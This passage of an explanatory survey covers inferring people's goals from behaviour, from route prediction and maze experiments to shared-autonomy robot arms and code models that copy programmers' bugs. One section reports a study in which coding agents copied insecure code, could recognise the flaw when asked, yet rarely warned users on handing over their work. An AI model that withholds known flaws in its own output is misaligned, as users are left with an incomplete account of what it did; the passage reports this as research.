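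The goal-based model was clearly more accurate when the destination was known. It predicted 91.0 percent of 55,725 turns correctly, and 93.2 percent when it also used the time, day and traffic reports. The best habit predictor got 86.2 percent right, and random guessing 46.4 percent. For whole routes, the goal-based model's predictions overlapped with 82.6 percent of the distance driven, compared with 62.5 percent for the habit predictor and 72.5 percent for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route.

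Giving the habit predictor more detail about the destination made it less accurate. It predicted 85.8 percent of turns correctly with the whole map treated as one destination, but 59.3 percent with the map divided into four million cells, because few earlier trips had gone to the same cell. The goal-based model could learn from every trip how much drivers mind a mile of interstate, and apply that at intersections where it had no data.

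However, these habit predictors were simple tables of counts. A modern neural network given each road's features could also share what it learned across intersections, so the gap would probably be smaller today. Most of the benefit also seems to have come from learning a reward function at all. In the maximum-entropy paper by Ziebart and colleagues, their method's routes overlapped with 78.8 percent of the distance driven, compared with 77.7 percent for the next-best method of learning a reward function.

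Inferring an unknown destination was harder. The model applied Bayes' rule, giving more probability to places that the route so far had approached efficiently. In a test on 1,881 trips, its guess was off by an average of 6.7 kilometers after a tenth of the trip, compared with 9.3 kilometers for the best habit predictor. After nine tenths, the errors were 3.3 and 6.4 kilometers. An earlier system that also assumed efficient driving was nearly as accurate as the goal-based model throughout the second half of the trip. Ziebart and colleagues expected ordinary drivers' destinations to be much easier to predict than those of taxi drivers, who go to so many different places.

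### How people judge goals in a maze

Psychologists have used inverse planning to explain how people interpret each other's behavior. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 99 short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals to 16 people. They told participants that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

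The researchers compared the average ratings with the inferences of several inverse planning models, all using a Boltzmann-style error model. In the best model, the alien could occasionally change its goal, and the model's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's ratings. A model with one fixed goal reached 0.82. It could explain a detour only as noise, so it fitted the ratings best with a low β.

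Some of the mazes tested the same reasoning as the closed road example. The alien walked around a wall and reached a point where its latest steps fitted goals A and B equally well. People rated the two goals about equally likely if the wall was solid, but they rated A nearly twice as likely as B if the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B, because an alien heading for B would have used the gap. People therefore took into account a route that the alien could have taken but didn't.

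A much simpler rule, which assumed that the goal was whatever the last step led toward, did almost as well in this experiment. Its correlation with people's answers was 0.96, because it and inverse planning made similar predictions for most of the animations. In another experiment that distinguished the two better, 23 people watched an alien reach a goal by one or more routes, sometimes with the same detour from different starting points, and then predicted its route from a new start. A model that allowed for a stop on the way had a correlation of 0.96 with people's answers. The last-step rule had a correlation of 0.54, even after the researchers adapted it to the task, and a model that assumed a single destination had none.

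These correlations measure agreement with human judgment, which could be wrong about real people's goals. The experiments also made the task much easier by telling participants that the aliens had goals and, in the first experiment, marking those goals on the screen. No single model fitted best in every experiment, so a designer must still decide what kinds of goal to allow for. Later research has extended the approach well beyond mazes. *What people learn from punishment*, for example, uses inverse planning to model what observers infer about an authority's motives from its choice of punishment.

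People seem to combine goal inference with habit prediction. In *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat*, participants predicted the moves of a threatening virtual agent. Their predictions were explained by a combination of learning which actions the agent usually took and inferring what it wanted. Almost all participants could also report the agent's preferences more accurately than chance.

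### Planning for every goal

Inverse planning takes a lot of computation because the planner has to run for every goal in the set. This is easy when the only goals are a café and a library, but if a user might or might not want each of 20 things, there are more than a million combinations to plan for. The formula for routes adds more computation, since turning exp(−cost) into a probability requires a sum over all possible routes. Ziebart and colleagues computed this sum efficiently by working through the road network one step at a time, but many problems have no such map.

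One response is to do the heavy computation in advance, during training. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) notes that the sum is hard to estimate and instead trains a model to map observed behavior directly to a probability for each goal.

Another response is to plan only for goals that seem plausible. In *PREDICT* (2024), Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues had a language model guess a user's preferences and a planner act on them. If the result differed from what the user had done, the language model revised its guess, up to three times for each example. It then discarded preferences that the user's other examples didn't support. They reported a 66.2 percent improvement over behavioral cloning in a small grid world, where simulated users collected objects with the colors and shapes they liked. The planner in this test could turn any correct guess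 into the right route, which would be hard to do outside a grid.

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, predict behavior without inferring goals. They argue that much everyday behavior follows scripts, such as waiting for the green light and then crossing, and can be predicted without knowing where the person is going. In their method, ROTE, a language model writes many short programs that might have produced the observed actions. ROTE then uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each program is, as inverse planning does with goals. Generating the programs takes time, but running them is fast, so predicting many steps ahead takes far less time than with an inverse planner that has to plan again at each step.

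ROTE predicted people's moves in a grid world more accurately than a behavior-cloning model or an inverse planner that used a language model, and about as accurately as human observers did. After watching a scripted character for 20 steps, it also predicted the character's moves in a different grid more accurately than the other methods did, though less accurately than in the original grid. A habit can therefore carry over to a new place if the system stores it as a rule, such as "patrol counterclockwise".

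The test with people favored scripts, because the ten players acted out scripts the researchers had written. Even so, human observers were much better than ROTE at predicting players with a clear goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. ROTE beat the other methods in a household simulator where AI agents did chores, but forcing its programs into a rigid script format made its predictions there significantly worse. Jha and colleagues suggest inverse planning may suit such settings better.

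### One imitation policy per goal

Planners are also weak models of people because they don't have people's habits. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a person who sometimes walks to a grocery store northeast of home and sometimes to a workplace southeast of it. Two routes to the store take equally long, but the person always starts north, through a park. One day the person starts east. For a planner, that would be an equally good first step toward either destination, so inverse planning can't use it to tell which one the person is heading for. Anyone who knew the person's habits would guess work.

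GRAIL infers goals from learned habits instead of using a planner. It trains a separate policy for each goal on recordings of people or machines pursuing that goal. Given a new path, it selects the goal whose policy's actions most closely match the observed ones. The policies can come from behavioral cloning or from two more elaborate imitation methods, one of which also learns a reward function. Without a planner, recognizing a goal takes only a quick pass through each policy.

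Elhadad and colleagues built a version of the grocery example in a small grid with two goals. Given the first 20 to 40 percent of a path, all three kinds of GRAIL identified the goal perfectly. A rival method that used reinforcement learning to find the best route to each goal scored 0.3 to 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is no better than guessing.

Another test used characters that made needless turns on the spot. With six possible goals and only the first tenth of the path visible, the version of GRAIL based on cloning scored 0.42 and the rival 0.31. When the characters took the shortest path, cloning scored 0.37 and the rival 0.51, and cloning did worse than the rival in every grid test with perfect behavior. So planning for the best route works well when people behave optimally, and imitation has the advantage when they have consistent quirks. Cloning also trained much faster,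 taking about 5 seconds per goal compared with 300 for the rival.

GRAIL combines the two kinds of user model and has some of the weaknesses of each. Like inverse planning, it can only choose from a fixed list of goals, and the tests used at most six. Like cloning, it depends on recordings, and someone must label each one with the goal behind it, which an ordinary action log doesn't contain. It also selects a single goal without considering how often the user pursues each one, so the walker's 18 café mornings wouldn't affect its choice.

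All the behavior in these experiments was synthetic, and the surroundings stayed the same between training and testing. If the street to the café closed, GRAIL's café policy would still predict the usual turn, so a walker who went straight to reach the café another way would look like someone going to the library.

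## New situations: evidence from assistive and imitating robots

An assistive robot arm often meets new situations, because the objects on a kitchen table are rarely in the same place twice. It is also slow to operate with a joystick, which typically controls two directions of movement at once, while the robot's hand can move and turn in six. The user therefore has to keep switching modes. With shared autonomy, the robot does some of this work itself. Some versions infer the user's goal, and others rely on recordings of how skilled operators move.

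### Mixing the person's command with the robot's

The classic method is *predict-and-blend*, which Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa put into general form in the early 2010s. The robot applies Bayes' rule to the joystick commands, as the goal model did to the walker's moves, to estimate which object the user wants. It then plans its own movement toward the most likely object and mixes the two commands:

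executed command = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

The number α (alpha) is the robot's share of control, from 0 to 1. Suppose the user steers the hand left toward a cup at 10 centimeters per second, but the robot's best guess is that the user wants a canteen straight ahead. With α = 0.2, the hand moves left at 8 centimeters per second and forward at 2. With α = 0.8, it moves left at 2 and forward at 8, and the user has to push against the robot to reach the cup.

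Designers usually let α grow with the robot's confidence. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) tested a version in which confidence is zero beyond a set distance from the nearest object and rises steadily to 1 as the hand reaches it.

The robot also must not treat its own movements as evidence of what the user wants. If it steered toward the canteen and then updated its belief from the path of the hand, it would become more confident that the user wanted the canteen without learning anything from the user. The smart pantry had the same problem with Doritos. Javdani and colleagues avoid it by counting only the user's joystick commands as evidence.

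### Helping before the goal is clear

Predict-and-blend offers little help until the robot is fairly sure of the goal. Javdani and colleagues' own method uses the whole belief instead. For each possible goal, it works out how much effort would remain after a given movement, then averages these amounts:

expected remaining cost = sum over goals of P(goal) × remaining cost for that goal

The robot makes the movement with the lowest average. If two objects stand side by side at the far end of the table, moving forward brings the hand closer to both, so the robot can help even when both are equally likely to be the goal. Once the hand is directly between them, no movement helps with both, and the robot needs more input from the user. To keep the calculation fast, the method assumes that the robot will know the goal at the next step, so the robot never moves just to find out what the user wants.

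Ten people with experience in robotics tried both methods, using joysticks to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with the belief-based method and moved the joysticks less, but they tended to prefer predict-and-blend. Their average rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer predict-and-blend) to 7 (prefer the belief-based method). In such a small group, that preference could be due to chance, but they also felt significantly more in control with predict-and-blend. One complained that the robot seemed to have "a mind of its own" when it used the belief-based method. Some let the robot do most of the task with that method, while those who preferred predict-and-blend often pushed against its movements.

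On a harder task, users preferred the belief-based method. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), 23 people used a robot arm to position a fork above one of three bites of food. With the belief-based method, they succeeded more often and finished faster than with predict-and-blend or the joystick alone, and eight of the 22 people in the analysis never had to switch control modes.

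Predict-and-blend was little better than the joystick alone, because the robot had no confident prediction of the user's goal 69 percent of the time. Reaching one took 29 seconds on average, and by then the user had usually finished the hardest part, turning the fork to point down. Every bite required this turn, so a robot could do it without predicting which bite the user wanted.

Javdani and colleagues also tested a fully autonomous robot that chose the bite itself. It was the fastest of the four methods, but people tended to prefer plain joystick control. One participant said the robot "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

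In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) proved that, under certain assumptions, the robot's best share of control falls as its uncertainty about the goal rises. This uncertainty matters much less when one movement serves all the possible goals than when different goals call for different movements.

### Copilots that name no goal

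An *action-level copilot* corrects the user's commands without estimating a goal. It learns from recordings which actions experts take in each situation and nudges the user's command toward them. This is close to habit prediction, except that the habits are those of the recorded experts, who may not include the user.

A *diffusion copilot*, for example, uses a neural network trained to remove random noise that was added to recorded expert actions. When the user gives a command, the copilot adds some noise to it and then uses the network to remove the noise, which brings the command closer to what an expert would have done. Adding more noise corrects the command more strongly but preserves less of the original. Another version intervenes only when it rates its own action above the user's.

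Such a copilot needs no list of goals, but it can only steer toward movements like those in its training data. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* that it may struggle with unfamiliar tasks. If all the recordings show people picking up cups, a user who wants to slide a cup aside may find the robot's hand moving to grasp it.

Recent copilots use much larger models. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, combined joystick commands with a pretrained robot policy that receives camera images and a written instruction. When the user lets go of the joystick, the policy has full control. When the user steers, SAPS can hand over control completely, split it equally, or set the robot's share by how well the two commands agree:

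α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

Here θ is the angle between the commands. The robot's share is 99.8 percent when they point the same way, 50 percent when they are at right angles and 0.2 percent when they point in opposite directions. SAPS can therefore yield to a correction without estimating what the user wants.

In a study with 14 people, the policy alone succeeded in 8.3 percent of attempts at two tasks with a real robot arm. People using only a joystick succeeded in 34.5 percent, and people using SAPS succeeded in 64 to 77 percent, depending on how SAPS shared control. In simulation, Zhou and colleagues also moved an object away from its position in the training data. The policy's success rate fell as the distance grew, but it stayed high when an expert user guided the policy.

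The pull toward familiar movements showed up in the simulated tasks, where an equal split gave the same 44 percent success rate as the joystick alone, while the angle rule reached 75 percent. An equal split cancels out commands that are equal and opposite, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that it failed to reduce users' workload because one task required steady movement in the opposite direction to the policy's.

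Corrections can also become training data. *BlenDAgger* (2026) blends the user's command with the policy's, without using a goal set, then retrains the policy on the blended actions. Like DAgger, it collects data in the situations the policy leads to.

### A goal missing from the list

A robot that infers goals can fail in a different way, when the user's goal is not among those it considers. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) set up this failure deliberately in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*. They asked 18 people to grasp an object behind two others, but the robot's goal set contained only the two in front. The robot's confidence in a goal depended more on how close the hand was to it than on whether the user was steering toward it. The path to the target ran between the two known objects, so the robot was always confident in one of them and could take up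 to 80 percent of control.

People did significantly worse with this assistance than with the joystick alone. The robot kept switching between the two wrong objects, and one user concluded that it was "stuck in an infinite loop". Frustration averaged 5.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.6 for the joystick alone, and nobody preferred the assistance. The same assistance had greatly reduced joystick use in another task where the goal set was complete.

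A robot can become nearly certain of a wrong goal if the true goal is missing from the set it considers, as with the walker on the way to the dentist. Suppose a user would make the observed movements with a probability of 1 in 1,000 if they wanted the cup and 1 in 100,000 if they wanted the canteen. Both goals explain the movements badly, but if the robot starts by treating them as equally likely, it ends up giving the cup a probability of 99 percent.

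*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) reports this effect with a simulated arm. As the arm followed the best path to a goal the robot didn't know, the robot's belief in one of the two goals it did know quickly rose to almost 1. A robot that based its share of control on that belief would have taken over completely.

### Handing back control

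Zurek and colleagues' remedy is to measure how well the most likely goal explains the user's movements, and return control to the user if it explains them badly. They use β from the Boltzmann model, which sets how strongly a person favors better actions. Most shared-autonomy systems fix β in advance. Zurek and colleagues estimate it separately for each goal, roughly as

β = (time steps × directions of control) / (2 × extra cost)

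The extra cost is how much worse the user's path has been than the best path to that goal. The version used in the experiments adds a constant to the extra cost so that a perfect path doesn't make β infinite. The robot's share of control is 1 − 1/β if β is above 1, and zero otherwise.

For example, suppose the user has steered in three directions for ten time steps. An extra cost of 3 for the cup gives a β of 5, and the robot's share of control is 80 percent. An extra cost of 30 gives a β of 0.5, and the user keeps full control even if the cup is still the most likely goal on the list.

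A low β for every goal suggests that the user's true goal is missing from the robot's set. The robot then asks for a few demonstrations, learns a reward function from them by inverse reinforcement learning, and adds it to the set. In tests with an expert user, the robot left the user in control during an unknown reaching task and an unknown pouring task, then helped with both after learning them. A robot that set its share of control by distance steered toward a known goal near the path. In a separate user study, the new method did better than earlier ones when the goal was missing and about as well when it was known.

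*SARI*, a 2024 system by Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, also builds up its assistance from earlier interactions. Fu and colleagues note that it is still limited to behavior it has seen before.

The robot can hand back control when it should keep helping, because β can be low even when the robot knows the user's goal. Someone who is bad with a joystick or misunderstands the controls will produce a poor path to a known goal, and the robot may then withdraw its help from the person who needs it most. The robot can also withdraw too slowly. If the path to an unknown goal starts out the same as the path to a known one, the known goal will seem to explain the user's input well until the paths separate.

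### Proposing goals as the task unfolds

A robot that hands back control stays out of the user's way but leaves them to do the new task alone. It could help sooner if it built its set of possible goals during the task. Belsare and colleagues' own system does this by treating every object seen by a camera on the robot's hand as a possible goal. In the task with the hidden target, it was much faster and required less joystick input than the robot with the incomplete list.

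In *GUIDER*, Kenny, Contreras and colleagues (2026) similarly used camera data to find places the robot could grasp. When they replayed recordings of one operator, the system identified the right target in all 20 steps, on average about 50 seconds before the first grasp. The system didn't assist the operator, so the study doesn't show whether earlier knowledge of the target would have helped.

A list of objects still leaves out what the user wants to do with them. Someone reaching for a sponge may want to wipe a plate or put the sponge away. Fu and colleagues therefore had a language model propose whole tasks, such as "open the oven". Their method, a *particle filter*, keeps a set of guesses, adjusts their probabilities as evidence comes in, and occasionally replaces the set.

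The language model receives a description of the scene and a list of the goals the user has completed or rejected. It proposes many goals in parallel, and the system groups those that mean the same thing. The system stops going through the proposals when it estimates a 95 percent chance that another one would repeat a goal already proposed. It bases this estimate on how many goals have come up only once. After 40 proposals, for example, it can stop if there are no more than two such goals. It then drops the goals that came up only once and gives a higher starting probability to those that came up more often.

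The robot compares the user's joystick commands with the movement that would serve each goal. When one goal's probability passes 80 percent, the robot starts to help with it, but with only a 10 percent share of control. If the user's command points more than 90 degrees away from the movement for every goal, the robot gives no help, and the language model uses this information in its next proposals.

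The movements come from short programs that the language model writes, such as one for opening an oven. The robot records what the user does by hand, and the language model uses the recording to write a new program or improve an old one.

### Twelve people, four methods

Fu and colleagues compared their method with a plain joystick, SAPS and another goal-inferring system, CASPER. CASPER uses a vision-language model to guess a single task from the user's recent movements. Once the user's intent is confirmed, the robot carries out the whole task by itself.

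Twelve people used all four methods for tabletop tasks, with 90 seconds for each task. For two of the three scenes, SAPS had trained on ten demonstrations of each task, and the two goal-inferring systems started with programs for the tasks. None of these systems had been prepared for the third scene, and users repeated its tasks three times with the new method so that it could learn them. The goal-inferring systems were not given the task in advance. SAPS had an advantage because users stated the goal to it aloud.

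On the familiar tasks, the new method succeeded more often than SAPS and CASPER and took less time. On the unfamiliar tasks, SAPS succeeded about 67 percent of the time, even though it had the goal from the start. The new method reached 100 percent by the third attempt, but on the first attempt the user had to do the whole task by hand because the robot had no program for it. A language model could suggest what a person might want to do in a new scene, but the robot still needed a demonstration of how to do it.

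The new method reduced the time people spent with their hands on the controls, but it was no faster than the plain joystick and its success rate was about the same. Fu and colleagues report repeated attempts only for their own method, so some of the improvement may have come from users' practice.

CASPER shows that inferring goals can make things worse. It often inferred the wrong task, and users had to override it until it got the task right. One complaint was that it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". On the unfamiliar tasks, it kept guessing even though it couldn't add programs for new goals. The new method used the same language model and started with the same programs, but it guessed more accurately. Its mistakes also probably did less harm, because the robot had only a small share of control.

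Eleven of the twelve participants preferred the new method, and one preferred the plain joystick. Eight ranked SAPS last, and users said it resisted their commands. SAPS did much better in Zhou and colleagues' study, where it roughly doubled the success rate of the joystick alone on a real arm, possibly because participants there had only 50 seconds and watched the arm through a webcam, while Fu and colleagues' participants sat beside the table. When people can already do the task well alone, a copilot helps them less and its resistance bothers them more.

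### The same purpose with a different object

Robots that learn by watching people have to select which parts of a demonstration to keep when the scene changes. In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on this. A robot receives a video of a person doing a task, or a written description of the video, and has to do the same task in its own scene. The scene may match the video, have the objects in other places, or contain a different object of the same kind, such as a glass teapot instead of a ceramic one. In the hardest condition, the robot has to achieve the same purpose with an object that works differently. For example, the person fills a cup from a teapot, but the robot has only a water tap.

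The researchers ran four of the models on a real two-armed robot. On tasks from their training data, the models succeeded in about 54 percent of attempts in each of the three easier conditions, but in only 39 percent when the object worked differently. The researchers also trained the models on ten demonstrations of each of five new tasks. On these, the models succeeded in about 40 percent of attempts in the easier conditions and 29 percent in the hardest one. The best model, XSkill, dropped from about 55 percent to 29 percent.

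Zhou and colleagues call this a collapse, but on average the models still succeeded about 70 percent as often as before. In simulation, performance on the training tasks didn't drop in the hardest condition. The researchers attribute this to the simulated substitute objects, which the robot could often handle with much the same movements as the originals.

New tasks were hard even when the objects stayed the same. Without robot demonstrations, no model averaged more than 13 percent on new tasks in simulation. On the real robot, the four models averaged about 20 percent, whether or not the object worked differently.

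Failing to recognize the purpose can't be the whole explanation. One of the four models, π0.5, received a written description of both the task's purpose and the person's movements. After the ten demonstrations, its success rate on new tasks still fell from 44 percent in a matching scene to 28 percent with an object that worked differently. Like SAPS in Fu and colleagues' study, it had the goal in words but often couldn't produce the actions needed to reach it.

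All nine models learn to reproduce recorded robot actions, given images and either a video or a description, and none explicitly infers a goal. The benchmark therefore shows a weakness of imitation, but not that goal inference would do better.

The researchers also tested whether the models were using the video at all by replacing it with a video of a different task while leaving the robot's scene unchanged. One model, Diffusion Policy, fell from 67 percent success at the original task to 3 percent or less. Another, ACT, still completed the original task in about 30 percent of attempts, compared with 81 percent with the right video. For ACT, the familiar objects were apparently sometimes enough to trigger the usual actions, so a household robot like this would sometimes stir the soup after its owner had shown it how to open a box.

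## User error: telling a mistake from a preference

A behavioral clone reproduces the user's mistakes, while goal inference can discount them only as far as its model of user error is accurate. With either method, to count the mistakes, a researcher has to know what the user wanted independently of what the user did.

In programming, researchers can often tell a mistake from a preference, because a programmer can describe what the code should do and tests can show whether it does it. Language models that complete code have learned largely by predicting what programmers wrote next. Researchers can therefore measure how often a model continues a programmer's mistakes when the programmer wanted working code.

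### Bugs that lead to more bugs

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) ran such a test on Codex, OpenAI's family of models trained on public code. Before each of 158 short programming problems, they showed the model three others with solutions that were either all correct or all subtly wrong. Typical mistakes were single-character typos and counts that were off by one.

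Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions than after the correct ones, so it was capable of better code than it produced. The gap grew with model size. An instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models still wrote more correct code than smaller ones, even after buggy examples. It attributes the gap to the training data, where buggy code probably tends to come before more buggy code.

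This is a reasonable forecast, since a programmer whose last three functions contained mistakes is more likely than most to make another. But the programmer wants the next function to work, and Codex's training objective didn't represent that. Chen and colleagues also considered whether the model did worse simply because the buggy examples were unusual. They thought this was unlikely to explain much, because they had chosen kinds of bugs common in public code.

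A single mistake in half-written code can make a model much less likely to complete it correctly. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) took half-written solutions to programming problems, reversed one operator in each, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and had four models finish the code. When the models continued the original code, between 41 and 55 percent of their solutions passed the tests, compared with between 0.5 and 3.1 percent when they continued the altered code. The models did better than that with no half-written code, when 4 to 9 percent of their solutions passed.

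The models had to leave the altered line in place, and some of the altered beginnings may have had no sensible correct ending, so copying mistakes don't explain all of this drop. When Dinh and colleagues let a separate repair program rewrite the finished code, the pass rate rose to between 22 and 26 percent. The program specialized in errors such as wrong operators and helped much less with real mistakes from programming contests.

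Models also reproduce mistakes that aren't in the prompt. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) collected 546 past bugs in Java projects and gave models only the code before each faulty line. GPT-4o reproduced the faulty line exactly in 152 cases and the corrected line in 151. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before it answers, reproduced the faulty line in 65 cases and the corrected line in 76. GPT-4o had probably memorized many of these lines, since both versions were public. On newer bugs, which were less likely to be in its training data, it reproduced the exact bug in 6 percent of cases and the exact fix in 11 percent.

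### Copying flaws in 2026

Newer models still have the problem. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) tested how well models adapt existing code that contains errors in its new context. GPT-4o succeeded in 53 percent of these tasks, compared with 69 percent when it completed the code without seeing the faulty version.

Companies now train coding models well beyond imitation, and the models work as agents that explore a project, write code and run it. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested five such agents on 20 pairs of tasks from real software projects. In each task, the agent had to fill in missing code where a careless solution would create a known security flaw. The two tasks in a pair differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. For example, one version checked that data would fit in the available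 memory and the other did not.

All five agents wrote secure code less often when the similar code was insecure, by 35.4 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 91 percent to 42 percent. The effect was smaller in a second experiment, where three agents wrote new web applications next to existing ones that they didn't need to consult. They wrote secure code 7.8 points less often on average when the existing applications were insecure rather than secure.

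The agents often knew enough to avoid the flaw. When Sun and colleagues asked three of them to review the insecure code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw 70 percent of the time on average. The researchers also asked the agents, in a separate copy of the conversation, why they had written the code that way. In 76.5 percent of cases, the agents said they had followed similarly flawed code elsewhere in the project. Yet they rarely warned about the flaw when they handed over their work. Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often, in about 12 percent of cases, and three of the five agents never did.

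An agent that follows existing code is usually doing what the programmer wants, since most projects benefit from consistency. But a repeated mistake looks like a convention. Sun and colleagues either warned the agents not to copy bugs or reminded them to write secure code. Both instructions narrowed the gap for every agent, but it remained between 11 and 32 points. In the web applications, agents warned about bugs also gained less from secure neighboring code than agents told to follow the existing style. The warning apparently made them rely less on existing code in general, including the parts worth copying.

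### How much error to expect

A goal-inferring system also has to decide which actions to discount as mistakes, and that decision depends largely on its error model. In the walker example, with β = 1, two straight moves raised the probability that the walker was going to the library from 0.10 to 0.86.

Suppose the designers expect people to be careless and set β to 0.2 instead. The model now assigns a probability of about 0.4 to a café-goer taking the slower route and about 0.6 to a library-goer going straight. Each straight move therefore multiplies the odds of library to café by only about 1.5. After the same two moves, those odds have risen from 1:9 to about 2.2:9, and the library's probability is 0.20. That probability would reach 0.86 only after ten straight moves.

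With β = 1, the system infers that the walker is probably going to the library. With β = 0.2, it infers that the walker is probably going to the café and has taken two poor routes in a row. The second conclusion might be right for a tourist without a map, but it is unlikely for someone who has lived in the town for years. If the designers know where the walker was going on some mornings and how much each minute matters to the walker, they can estimate β from those mornings. Otherwise, the system has to infer both the goals and β from the same moves.

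### Errors that no β can describe

For any positive β, the Boltzmann model assigns a higher probability to the better of two actions. Lowering β brings the two probabilities closer but never reverses their order. If a user takes the worse action most of the time, the model will therefore infer that this action is better.

The smart pantry's owner opened a bag of Doritos on 45 of 50 evenings, or odds of 9 to 1. From those evenings alone, a Boltzmann model infers that opening the bag is better for the owner than leaving it closed by (ln 9)/β, which is about 2.2 if β = 1. If the designers lower β to allow for more mistakes, the inferred advantage grows, because a more careless person would have to want the Doritos more to choose them as consistently.

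False beliefs and impatience are two common causes of repeated errors. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) includes both in its model of how a person plans, so that the system can infer the person's preferences and biases together.

A false belief can make a mistaken action look purposeful. Suppose the designers of the walker's system think that one café-goer in five wrongly believes that going straight is two minutes faster. The system then starts with three possibilities: a café-goer who knows the way (0.72), a café-goer who is mistaken (0.18) and a library-goer (0.10). With β = 1, two straight moves nearly rule out the café-goer who knows the way. But the probability that the walker is going to the library rises to only 0.34, because a mistaken café-goer would have made the same moves.

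More straight moves of this kind would never raise the library's probability above 0.36. The mistaken café-goer and the library-goer act alike at every such junction, so the odds between them stay at 1.8 to 1. To tell them apart, the system needs to observe something they would do differently, such as whether the walker turns back at a sign for the library.

The system needs a starting probability and a plan for every combination of a goal and a set of beliefs, so 10 goals and 50 sets of beliefs give 500 combinations. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) writes out the full calculation but simplifies it by assuming that the observed person knows the true state of their surroundings.

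### Wrong beliefs about the controls

A user may also be mistaken about how a machine works. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) infer a user's wrong beliefs about the controls from the user's behavior.

Suppose someone sits facing a robot arm, with a cup on their left and a canteen on their right. They push the joystick left to reach the cup, but the controls follow the robot's point of view, so the hand moves toward the canteen. Confused, they push left again. A goal-inferring system that assumes the user understands the controls will assign a high probability to the canteen being the goal. But every push was a sensible way to reach the cup, given what the user thinks the joystick does. A system that accounted for this misunderstanding could move the hand in the direction the user meant.

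The system can't tell from the pushes alone which explanation is right, because a user who understood the controls and wanted the canteen would also push left. One solution is to have the user start with a few practice movements toward targets the system knows. If the user pushes the wrong way for every target, the system can attribute the error to a misunderstanding of the controls. It can then account for that misunderstanding when it doesn't know the target, as long as the user hasn't learned the controls in the meantime.

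Goal inference is harder when people are still learning, because a beginner's actions are weaker evidence of their goal than the same person's actions a month later. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that watches someone who performs badly at first and then improves. In one version, the learner's average shortfall compared with a good fixed strategy shrinks toward zero over time. In the other, the learner's behavior gradually approaches a Boltzmann model. The researchers prove guarantees for some methods of inferring the learner's preferences in these settings and show that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

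Some mistakes come from not planning far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, models a person who plans a little, acts, and then plans again. The system can infer a goal even from actions that fail to reach it. If someone walks into a dead end on the way to a door, it can infer that they wanted the door but hadn't looked far enough ahead, whereas a system that assumed perfect planning would have to infer that they wanted to be in the dead end.

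### Impatience and the small bags

Impatience could explain why the pantry's owner buys small bags of Doritos but finishes large ones. A common model of impatience, *hyperbolic discounting*, divides the value of each outcome by 1 + *k* × delay, where *k* measures how impatient the person is.

Suppose eating a large bag gives the owner 6 units of pleasure at once and 10 units of discomfort and regret the next day, and *k* is 1 per day. When the bag is in front of the owner, the pleasure counts for 6 and the regret for 10/2 = 5, so they eat. In a shop a week earlier, the pleasure counts for 6/8 = 0.75 and the regret for 10/9 = 1.11, so the same values and level of impatience lead them to leave the large bag on the shelf.

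A system with this model could infer from the two kinds of choices that the owner would be better off without the large bags. But it would conclude this only because its designers had decided that the extra weight on immediate pleasure is a mistake. If they had decided it was a preference, the system would predict the same purchases and eating.

### Many ways to split one policy

A system cannot work out from behavior alone both what people want and how they go wrong, even with unlimited data. It also needs further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

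They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*. Here, a planner is whatever turns a person's goals into actions, including all of the person's biases and mistakes. For any reward function, it produces a policy, so the person's actual policy π is

π = *p*(*R*)

Suppose an observer knows π completely, so they can predict what the person will do in every situation. The observer must then split π into the right planner and the right reward function.

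Many splits exist because we can pair any reward function with a planner that ignores its input and always produces the person's policy, π. Every such pair fits the person's behavior perfectly, so behavior alone can't rule out any reward function.

Some of these splits are easy to describe. Imagine that the pantry's owner opens a bag every evening. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the owner |
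|---|---|---|
| Rational: always takes the best action | *R*: opening the bag is good | Wants Doritos and gets them |
| Perverse: always takes the worst action | −*R*: opening the bag is bad | Wants to avoid Doritos and always fails |
| Indifferent: follows a fixed routine whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing |

The second explanation works because the two reversals cancel out. The perverse planner does for any reward function what the rational planner would do for its negative, so given −*R* it behaves exactly as the rational planner does given *R*. Reversing both the planner and the reward function turns any explanation of anyone's behavior into an equally accurate one with the opposite goals.

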